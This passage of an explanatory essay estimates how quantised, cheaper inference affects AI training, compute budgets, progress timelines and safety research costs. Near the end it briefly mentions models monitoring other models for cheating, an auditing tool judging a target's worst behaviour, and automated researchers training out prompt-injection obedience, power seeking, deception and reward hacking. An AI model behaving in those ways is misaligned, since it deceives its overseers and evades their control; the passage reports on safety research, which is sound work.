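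Xi and colleagues found that answer length mattered. When answers of under 4,000 tokens were generated in 8 bits and used for training in 16 bits, training went as well as it did in 16 bits throughout. At 8,000 tokens the results were worse than with 16 bits throughout, and at 16,000 accuracy collapsed after 20 steps. They also compared six combinations of model, answer length and training data. Two of the mixed-precision runs never converged, and the other four had average test scores between 2.9 and 10.3 points below their 16-bit equivalents. Length can't be the whole explanation, because one model failed at 8,000 tokens but trained tolerably at 16,000.

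How hard the task was for the model also mattered. 8-bit rollouts worked for a model that was already good at the task, but a model that still had to learn how to reason through the problems fell behind. This is a problem for developers, who use reinforcement learning mainly to teach models things they can't yet do.

### Corrections and their costs

The usual remedy is importance sampling, which weights each token by the learner's probability for it divided by the writer's. If the writer gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the learner gives it 0.36, the token counts 1.2 times as much in the adjustment. If the learner gives it 0.15, it counts half as much. A few very large weights can make training erratic, so Qiu and colleagues capped weights at 2.

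This needs little extra computing, since the learner has to process the answers anyway. But the cap leaves part of the error in place, and the correction would be incomplete even without the cap. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out, each weight corrects the choice of the next token given the text so far, but doesn't account for the possibility that the learner would rarely have written that text.

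On their 8-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found that importance sampling was enough for 8-bit rollouts to give about the same accuracy on competition mathematics as 16-bit ones. Accuracy was noticeably lower without it.

The results were less reassuring for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that sends each token through a few of them. A small rounding error can make the router send a token through different experts. Qiu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind in two set-ups. The corrected 8-bit rollouts kept pace with 16-bit ones in one set-up, but in the other the mismatch grew until the run crashed at around step 700.

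Kimi K2.6 works this way too, so the problem matters for the trillion-parameter example. Qiu and colleagues reduced the mismatch by leaving the router at 16 bits. The Shopee team recorded the router's choices during writing and made the learner reuse them, which cut the typical disagreement from around a thousandth to a ten-thousandth.

Another solution is to run the learner in 8 bits as well. All six of Xi and colleagues' combinations then converged, finishing between 3 points below and 2 points above the 16-bit runs. Qiu and colleagues' 8-bit learner also got through the training that had crashed with a 16-bit one. One run collapsed after about 500 steps when they used the 8-bit format that is more precise but covers a narrower range everywhere, so they had to choose the learner's number formats carefully. They saw no significant speed-up in the learner itself, because loading data, scoring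 answers and copying weights took up much of its time.

Training on 4-bit rollouts is harder. In *QUADS*, Zhuge, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 25 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with answers of up to about 33,000 tokens. When a 4-bit copy of the model wrote the answers and a 16-bit copy learned from them without correction, training collapsed after roughly 150 steps. The model ended with an average score of 51.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 73.2% when both copies used 16 bits.

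Zhuge and colleagues then quantised the weights and the activations separately, and found that quantising the activations caused most of the damage. The writer receives an exact copy of the learner's weights, so if the learner rounds its own copy in the same way, both use the same weights. But each side computes its own activations, and these differ slightly even before rounding. Four-bit values are so far apart that rounding can turn a tiny difference into a large one.

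They therefore used quantisation-aware training for the weights only, which raised the average score to 71.1%. For the activations, they had the writer calculate its rounding errors and add back a 4-bit correction for the half of the channels with the largest errors. This raised the score to 72.9%, the same as with 8 bits throughout, but slowed the writer by 5–9%. The final system generated text about 16% faster than an 8-bit one, although the chips' peak speed is about twice as high for 4-bit arithmetic as for 8-bit. If rollouts take 70% of the time, generating them 16% faster makes the whole run about 11% faster.

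Crashes also cost money. Suppose 8-bit rollouts make each run 1.2 times as fast, but one run in five fails at the very end and has to start again. On average, the developer pays for 1.25 runs to get one usable model, which more than cancels the saving. The failure rate is invented, but the example shows why a small speed-up is worth little without reliable training.

Am8ryllis's design might suffer less from this mismatch than 4-bit models do. With ternary weights and two-valued activations, its sums would be whole numbers, which the learner and the writer can both calculate exactly. If the learner used the same rounded values as the writer, the two would in principle agree perfectly. That would make the network unusually convenient for reinforcement learning, which strengthens the objection. But this is only a theoretical possibility, and such a network might not learn well.

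### Cheaper pretraining is a separate saving

Developers can also use fewer bits for the arithmetic in ordinary next-token training, which lowers the cost of training directly. Eight-bit pretraining is already established, and Qiu and colleagues credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with the first industrial-scale success.

Four-bit pretraining still loses some quality. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's prediction error was about 1% higher than with 16-bit training, and the gap widened to 1.5% late in the run. The paper's own method reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.58% on a much smaller model (1.3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens).

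These savings shouldn't count as an effect of a method that only makes inference cheaper. Neither rounding a finished model nor training a ternary one normally makes pretraining cheaper, so Am8ryllis's assumption mostly holds there. Savings on inference and training overlap in reinforcement learning, because when the model generates text at low precision, the best way to fix the problems this causes is often to train it at low precision too.

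### Most development computing happens outside the final run

A developer's computing bill also covers far more than the training run that produces the released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much three companies spent on final runs and compared each company's total with its spending on research and development compute. They worked out most of the costs from the amount of arithmetic each model needed, how efficiently the chips probably ran, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

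| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The margins of error are wide. About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%.

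The OpenAI figure depends on a guess about accounting. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training in 2024, plus $1 billion as that year's share of research costs it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research. Assuming three years would lower the share spent on final runs to about 8%, and counting only the reported $1 billion would raise it to 12%. In each case, most of the money went to something other than final runs.

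The remainder went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material written by models) and models the companies never released. Writing synthetic data is almost entirely inference. Reinforcement learning experiments also involve a lot of inference, but pretraining experiments involve very little. Employees' use of the company's own models is inference too. None of the three companies has published what share of its research and development compute is inference.

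In an invented example, if a developer used 10% of its research and development compute for synthetic data and 40% for reinforcement learning, and rollouts took 70% of the reinforcement learning compute, inference would account for 38% of the total. Idle machines would lower the real share, since faster inference saves nothing while chips sit idle between experiments. Denain and Wu note that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

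A low share of 0.3 and a high share of 0.6 are reasonable assumptions for the rest of the argument. If the cost of inference halves, the formula gives overall gains of about 1.18 and 1.43, so the same budget would pay for about 18% or 43% more research and development. The next table adds two smaller savings.

| Change in inference | Speed-up, s | Overall gain if f = 0.3 | Overall gain if f = 0.6 |
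|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as cheap, roughly 16 bits to 4 at moderate load | 2 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| 4 bits to ternary, estimated for the trillion-parameter model | 1.3 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| 8 bits to 4, as Zhuge and colleagues measured for rollouts | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The shares are assumptions, as is applying one speed-up to every kind of inference. For a developer who already runs 4-bit models, the ternary proposal belongs in the middle row, but only if the ternary model loses no quality.

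### Chips freed from serving customers

Cheaper inference can also help research by freeing chips that now serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use.

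Halving the cost of serving those customers would free about $1.2 billion. If Anthropic moved all of it to training, research and internal use, spending on them could rise by about 20%. This is close to an upper limit, because Anthropic also told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, so it might use many of the freed chips to serve them instead. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how the pool is divided.

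The effect would be smaller at a company with few customers. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $183 million on research and development compute in the first half of 2025 and only $9 million on inference for customers. Halving its inference spending would have paid for about 2.5% more research and development compute.

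## Estimate what cheaper inference does to AI timelines

A developer that can afford 43% more research and development compute won't reach a given capability 43% sooner. Some of the work depends on people or data, not chips, and the developer may use some of the freed chips to serve customers. The effect also depends on how much AI progress now comes from running models for longer rather than training better ones.

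### Longer answers as a source of progress

A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model. Cheaper training therefore makes a capable model available sooner, while cheaper inference lets people afford to use it for a given job sooner. This distinction is less clear for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, because some of their abilities appear only when someone pays for a long answer.

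In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement comes from writing more tokens. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he took to be its starting point. Reinforcement learning had taught the newer model to make good use of up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord plotted its scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through them, and read off the score at the length of the older model's answers. Any improvement at equal length came from the training itself, and the rest came from writing more.

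| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and developers have released several generations of reasoning models since. Ord also had to guess which model Anthropic started from. If it was better than the older model, the training helped even less at equal length, which would strengthen his conclusion.

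Ord's *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference typically takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Such increases were practical at first because developers started from a tiny amount, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. After that, most further gains from this kind of training would require models to write many times more tokens, which raises the cost of every use. He concludes that adding computing power will drive less progress than people expected, and that timelines are therefore longer.

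If Ord is right, cheaper tokens matter a good deal. In the OpenAI chart behind his comparison, 100 times as much inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten. At a fixed budget, halving the price of tokens would add about 9 points, and quartering it about 18. The 1.3-fold saving from moving 4-bit weights to ternary would add between 3 and 4. Ord expects the cost of inference to slow progress, so his argument for longer timelines also implies that quantisation shortens them by lowering that cost.

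The effect is easiest to see where an AI system costs about as much as a person. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used data on agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He divided the cost of each software task by the time a human engineer would take to get the agent's hourly rate. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for the engineer. But near the limit of its ability, on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour. Ord infers that practical use of agents will increasingly lag behind what they can do in tests.

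Halving o3's hourly rate would still leave it more expensive than the engineer, but cutting it to a quarter would bring it down to about $88. Cutting the price of a cheap agent from 40 cents an hour to 20 would change few people's plans. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high, so o3 may never have cost more than the engineer.

### How long the cost lasts

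Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord published in February, accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but disputes that the added cost persists. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, as smaller models catch up with larger ones, models reason more concisely and hardware improves.

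Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. Ord read the slopes off a chart after OpenAI had removed the numbers from its horizontal axis. In much smaller experiments by other researchers, one method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as steeply as another, so the rate Ord found may not be typical. Epoch AI's own trend has weaknesses too. Small models trained on a larger model's output tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, and models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents.

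If costs fall this fast anyway, quantisation makes a task affordable only a little sooner. A fourfold saving brings the date forward by seven to ten months, and a 1.3-fold saving by six to nine weeks. Part of the trend may already come from quantisation, in which case adding the saving on top counts it twice.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for spending more on an agent relative to what a person would cost on the same task. Using more compute because the task is larger doesn't count. A job twice as long takes an agent roughly twice as many tokens, but it also takes a person twice as many hours, so the agent's relative cost stays the same. Progress from inference scaling runs out when the agent becomes more expensive than the person, whereas agents can keep taking on larger tasks at the same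 relative cost.

Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from agents completing larger tasks at a similar relative cost, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrating this use invented data, so the argument is a useful distinction and an informed guess. Ord's hourly rates are some evidence against that guess, since they tended to rise with task length, but they cover few models and rely on the doubtful prices. Ord has since taken up the closely related question of whether an AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time.

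If Redwood is right, cheaper tokens mostly make agents more profitable on work they can already do, and extend the range of that work only where returns have started to diminish. In Redwood's example, doubling the length of a task takes 8 times as much inference. At that rate, a fourfold saving would allow tasks about 1.6 times as long, and a 1.3-fold saving about 9% longer.

The right view probably depends on who is using the model. An ordinary business can often wait a year for a capability to become cheap. An AI developer wants to push its newest model to its limits on its own research immediately, so a lower price next year comes too late. Ord's account therefore fits frontier research better than it fits the rest of the economy.

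### Research labour bought by the token

Developers already buy a lot of this labour. A chart from an OpenAI report, which Willison reproduced in September 2026, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000. If tokens cost half as much, the same money would buy twice as much agent work, but progress might not double, because testing a new training method still requires training a model with it, which takes chips and time.

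How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for experiments. With enough careful thought, a researcher might design one experiment that is as informative as ten. But if all ten are necessary, a thousand more artificial researchers would mostly be waiting for chips to run experiments on.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research computing and employees. They measured how much the companies increased their research computing per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity above 1 means a company can replace one input with the other fairly easily, and 0 means it can't do so at all. Their simplest model gave an estimate of 2.58.

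Because larger models need larger experiments, they then counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If that is correct, extra AI labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data aren't enough to show which of these results is right. There were only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. This is close to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

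Other evidence is mixed. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing to find and validate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that a fixed supply of computing would slow automated research, but finds plausible workarounds. It concludes that the first systems to fully automate AI development could perhaps create dramatically better ones within months.

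Agents may also be able to do only some kinds of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and several prominent researchers have observed that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took them about 16 hours, or $2,500 in wages, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. Six AI models then worked on an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions.

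People in that contest spent most of their hours on ideas that failed. This suggests cheap tokens would help, because an agent at half the price can try twice as many ideas. But once the easy ideas are gone, most of the extra attempts will fail too, and every attempt still needs a training run.

We can estimate the effect of quantisation without settling this dispute, because quantisation frees up computing, while the bottleneck argument is about AI labour growing with computing fixed. A developer that needs fewer chips for rollouts and synthetic data can use the spare ones for experiments, and so can benefit without running more AI researchers.

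### Whether the loop feeds itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper dated September, ask whether AI's contribution to AI research is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing. Their model is a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if:

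return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They set the first term to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points on it when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), so the third term is 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point of capability, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and the higher-scoring Opus 4.8, would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

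The observed figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, but also that the return per point has been rising.

The gap between 9% and 15% is too uncertain to rely on heavily. In a July 2026 research note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose". They add that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

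The same model can be used to estimate the value of cheaper inference. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input indicates how much more of that input would help. If it spends 10% of the budget on running AI researchers, halving their cost would raise total research effort by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%. At a share of 30%, the gain would be 23%. No company publishes this share. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it is still small compared with the shares for staff and experiments, but they quote OpenAI's statement that internal coding inference grew 100-fold as a share of research compute in six months. If such growth continues, later savings on inference will raise research effort more than earlier ones.

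### Lower prices and total spending

Cheaper inference might also speed up AI by making it a bigger business. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found many more uses for the engines. If demand for tokens responds in the same way, lower prices will raise total spending on AI and help pay for larger training runs.

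Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose quantisation halves the cost of serving a token, and the provider passes the whole saving on to customers:

| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Customers' total spending | Chips needed to serve them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | unchanged |
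| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

The last two columns are the same because each token now brings in half as much money and needs half as much chip time. So when a provider cuts prices in line with costs, it can gain revenue or free chips for research, but not both. If it doesn't cut prices, it keeps its revenue and frees half its serving chips, provided competitors don't undercut it.

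Measured elasticities for AI tokens are hard to find. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) assumes that demand is highly elastic among independent developers, moderately elastic for consumer chatbots, fairly inelastic for business software and extremely inelastic for uses such as industrial robots. The paper predicts that overall demand will become less elastic as the last two groups grow, which would weaken the Jevons effect.

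Comparing the growth of token use with the fall in prices doesn't help much. Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, which suggests an elasticity between 1 and 1.4 using Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given capability falls 5 to 10 times a year, or 4.5 using Zhu's estimate that the price per token at constant capability falls 40% a year. Neither is a true elasticity, because models improved over the same period and people would have used them more even at unchanged prices.

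More revenue doesn't automatically lead to larger training runs either. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in their model, but point out that AI companies get most of the money they spend from investors, based on those investors' expectations, rather than from current revenue. Revenue still affects those expectations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the company signed several large deals for more computing in April.

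But money can't immediately create chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the following months. In the short run, extra revenue mainly lets these companies outbid others, such as firms that use the chips to recommend videos or advertisements. That speeds up frontier AI even if the world's total computing stays the same. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing, and their computing quadruples every year while the total triples, so they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the world could build more.

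### Who gets the saved chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, while demand for tokens grows by a factor of about 10. If both trends continue, the ratio of demand to supply will grow by a factor of 2.9 each year. A fourfold saving would offset about 15 months of that growth, and a 1.3-fold saving about three months.

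The estimates of demand are rough because they rely on sources such as the number of tokens Google processes and the heavy use of AI at Meta and Apple, extrapolated to software engineers everywhere. The totals also mix large and small models, and prices changed during the period. There was also no obvious worldwide shortage at the time. Epoch AI estimated potential demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. It put the capacity of Nvidia's newest chips at 20 billion tokens a second for short prompts, but only 500 million for the very long prompts that some agents use.

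Where chips are scarce, customers already want more computing than they can get. Anthropic, for example, has reduced customers' quotas at peak hours. A company that cared only about this quarter's income would use any chips freed by quantisation to serve those customers. But Tom's Hardware estimates that, in the same half-year as it reduced quotas, Anthropic spent roughly two and a half times as much on training, research and internal use as on serving customers. It evidently values research computing highly enough to turn some business away.

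If Anthropic divided freed chips in the same proportions as its existing ones, about 71% would go to research and internal use. Halving the cost of serving customers would then raise spending on research and internal use by about 14%, compared with 20% if all the freed chips went there. Anthropic may divide additional chips quite differently from existing ones, so this is only a starting point. The chips that serve customers also bring in revenue, some of which will later fund research.

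### Converting the saving into time

At a growth rate of 3.4 times a year, the world's capacity to serve tokens quadruples in about 1.1 years (ln 4 / ln 3.4). A fourfold gain from quantisation would therefore put capacity about 1.1 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. This is a one-time gain, after which capacity keeps growing 3.4 times a year from the higher level.

Most of this one-off gain is no longer available, because Epoch AI's estimate of capacity already assumes 4-bit weights. The saving on real racks was also about 2.1 times rather than 4, which equals about seven months of growth in serving capacity. Going from 4 bits to ternary would save 1.3 times, or eleven weeks of growth. A year's growth in serving capacity is also not a year of AI progress, because pretraining and staffing don't advance by a year with it.

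The other conversion starts from the earlier calculation that halving a developer's inference costs would multiply its research and development compute by 1.18 or 1.43. If the speed of progress is proportional to that compute raised to the power 0.4, progress would be 7% faster (1.18^0.4 = 1.07) or 15% faster (1.43^0.4 = 1.15).

Little published evidence supports 0.4. The survey numbers behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, imply an exponent of about 0.43. The rule that spending shares indicate usefulness gives a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If computing made up the rest, its exponent would be at most about 0.67, and lower if doing more research at once brings diminishing returns. If AI systems did all the research, computing would run both the researchers and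 the experiments, and the exponent might be closer to 0.8. The next table applies several exponents to the multipliers.

| Exponent | 4 bits to ternary (1.07 to 1.16) | Inference cost halved (1.18 to 1.43) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% to 3% faster | 3% to 7% faster |
| 0.4 | 3% to 6% faster | 7% to 15% faster |
| 0.6 | 4% to 9% faster | 10% to 24% faster |
| 0.8 | 6% to 13% faster | 14% to 33% faster |

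These percentages can be applied directly to a forecast only if the speed-up lasts for the whole period, nobody else would have found the same saving in the meantime, and every source of progress speeds up equally. Under those assumptions, if someone expects a dangerous level of AI in ten years, progress that is 7% or 15% faster would bring it about 8 or 16 months closer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model in which the length of tasks AI can complete grows half as fast if computing grows half as fast. In a model like that, the pace of progress depends on the growth rate of computing, so a one-off saving doesn't change it.

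Cunningham and colleagues' model gives a much smaller figure. In it, each discovery makes the next one harder, so a one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while and then leaves algorithms permanently somewhat better than they would have been. The model's return to research is 1, which means that 7% more effort eventually makes algorithms 7% more efficient. Algorithms already improve about threefold a year, so this is a head start of about three weeks, or about seven weeks with 15% more effort.

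The feedback loop lengthens the head start, because better algorithms produce better artificial researchers. At 9% a point, the strength of the loop is 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6, so each gain leads to a further gain almost 0.6 times as large. All the gains, including the first, add up to about 2.4 times the original. That turns three weeks into almost two months, and seven weeks into almost four.

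A developer could also use the saving for a larger training run. But training compute has been growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, so even a run 43% larger would be only about three months ahead of the trend.

These head starts depend heavily on the strength of the loop. At a strength of 0.9, the original gain would grow tenfold instead of 2.4 times, and a three-week head start would become about seven months. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and the model no longer gives a fixed head start. The same saving could therefore matter far more in a few years than now, if AI systems come to do most of the research.

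## Estimate what cheaper inference buys for safety research

Cheaper inference speeds up AI development, but it also lowers safety researchers' costs. How much they gain depends on how much of their work consists of running models. Interpretability researchers use language models to label the parts of a network. Evaluators run thousands of tests of a model's capabilities and behaviour. Developers use one model to monitor another for signs of cheating, and they have begun to give whole research projects to agents. All of this work is mostly inference. But someone trying to work out what it would mean for a superintelligence to be aligned may hardly need to run a model.

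### The price of labelling a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into many features. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as French slang. The autoencoder doesn't name the features, and there can be millions of them, so researchers show another language model some passages that activate a feature and ask it to describe what they have in common. They then test the description by asking a model to predict from it which other passages activate the feature.

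In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 this way would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Much of the saving probably came from an easier test. The older test, simulation, has a model predict how strongly the feature responds to each token, which took a prompt of about 24,000 tokens for five passages. Asking only which passages activate the feature took fewer than 800 tokens.

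Testing a label properly costs much more than writing it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) put the cost of writing a million labels at $200. Testing each one on 100 passages would add about $5,900 with the easier method, and between $36,000 and $187,000 with simulation. They also found a method that costs about $500 per million labels, but its scores agreed much less with human judgement.

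Token prices have fallen a great deal since then, but the cost per feature in later projects has gone up.

| Project | What the money buys | Cost per 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 2024 | interpretation with Llama 3.1 | $0.87 |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | labels, and tests on 100 passages | $6 |
| Language-specific features, 2025 | labels from GPT-4.1, and tests | $93 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 2026 | labels from GPT-5.2, tests with GPT-5 mini | $23.50 |
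| Boltz-1, 2026 | judging whether features are interpretable | $205 |

The third row comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), where labelling 540 features cost $5 and testing the labels cost $45. The fourth is from *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which works with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The last is from *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structure of molecules. These projects did different things, so the table doesn't track the price of the same work over time. But it suggests that researchers spend cheaper tokens on stronger models and more thorough checks, much as Jevons would have predicted.

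Researchers can also save money without quantisation. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), describing one set of GPT-2 features costs $1,088 with GPT-4o and $65 with GPT-4o-mini, a 17-fold saving. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* discards the features that contribute little to an answer before labelling any. Labelling all of the roughly 4,200 features that a single prompt activates in a small Llama model would cost $98, while labelling only the 100 most important costs $2.35. The Boltz-1 project would cut the bill for 2,048 features from $420 to $43 by first filtering out unstable ones, although the filter requires training several autoencoders. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reduces the cost of simulation from an estimated $3,600 per 100,000 features to $931 by using a cheaper scorer. Each of these savings roughly matches or exceeds the ideal fourfold gain from 4-bit weights.

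Labelling is also poorly suited to the savings from quantised weights. In Paulo and colleagues' easier test, the model reads about 17,000 tokens per feature and writes 240. Quantised weights mainly speed up writing, and only on a rack with spare capacity. Labelling jobs can easily run on a full rack because nobody is waiting for the answers. Anthropic already charges half price for requests that can wait, and the Boltz-1 project used this discount. Reinforcement learning involves writing very long answers, so capability research may benefit more from quantised weights than labelling does.

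Labelling a million features of the trillion-parameter model would cost $23,500, at $23.50 per thousand. If moving from 4 bits to ternary made inference 1.3 times cheaper, as estimated, the cost would fall to about $18,000. The saving would help, but few projects would have been impossible at the higher price.

It's also unclear how much understanding a million labels provide. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent test each label on new prompts and revise it up to four times. The revised label beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which model ran the agent. This is a good use for cheap inference, but most of the improvement came in the first round or two. When the original label won, it was usually because the feature was poorly defined or responded to several unrelated things,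 so more attempts wouldn't have helped.

### Audits and automated researchers

Evaluations can cost far more than labels because the model under test may work on a problem for hours. At Ord's rough figure of $350 per hour of human work that o3 replaced, a hundred attempts at a task that takes a person 90 minutes would cost over $50,000. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model is dangerous can't wait a year for the price to fall, so cheaper inference helps evaluators for the same reason it helps frontier developers.

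Audits of a model's behaviour usually consist of shorter conversations. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, an auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the target, and a judge model assesses the worst thing the target did. A researcher can use quantised models for the auditor and judge without changing the target.

The most ambitious use of inference for safety so far is to have agents do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to train out of open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters:

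- sycophancy
- giving in to jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, received a score and tried again. For all ten problems, the method at the top of the leaderboard also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues had a check to reject methods that damaged a model's abilities, but it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

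They also asked 28 human researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours to develop a method. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could test and revise about 150 methods for each problem. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The humans also may not have been the strongest in the field. The comparison does show that agents can try many plausible methods, which is useful when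 a good benchmark exists.

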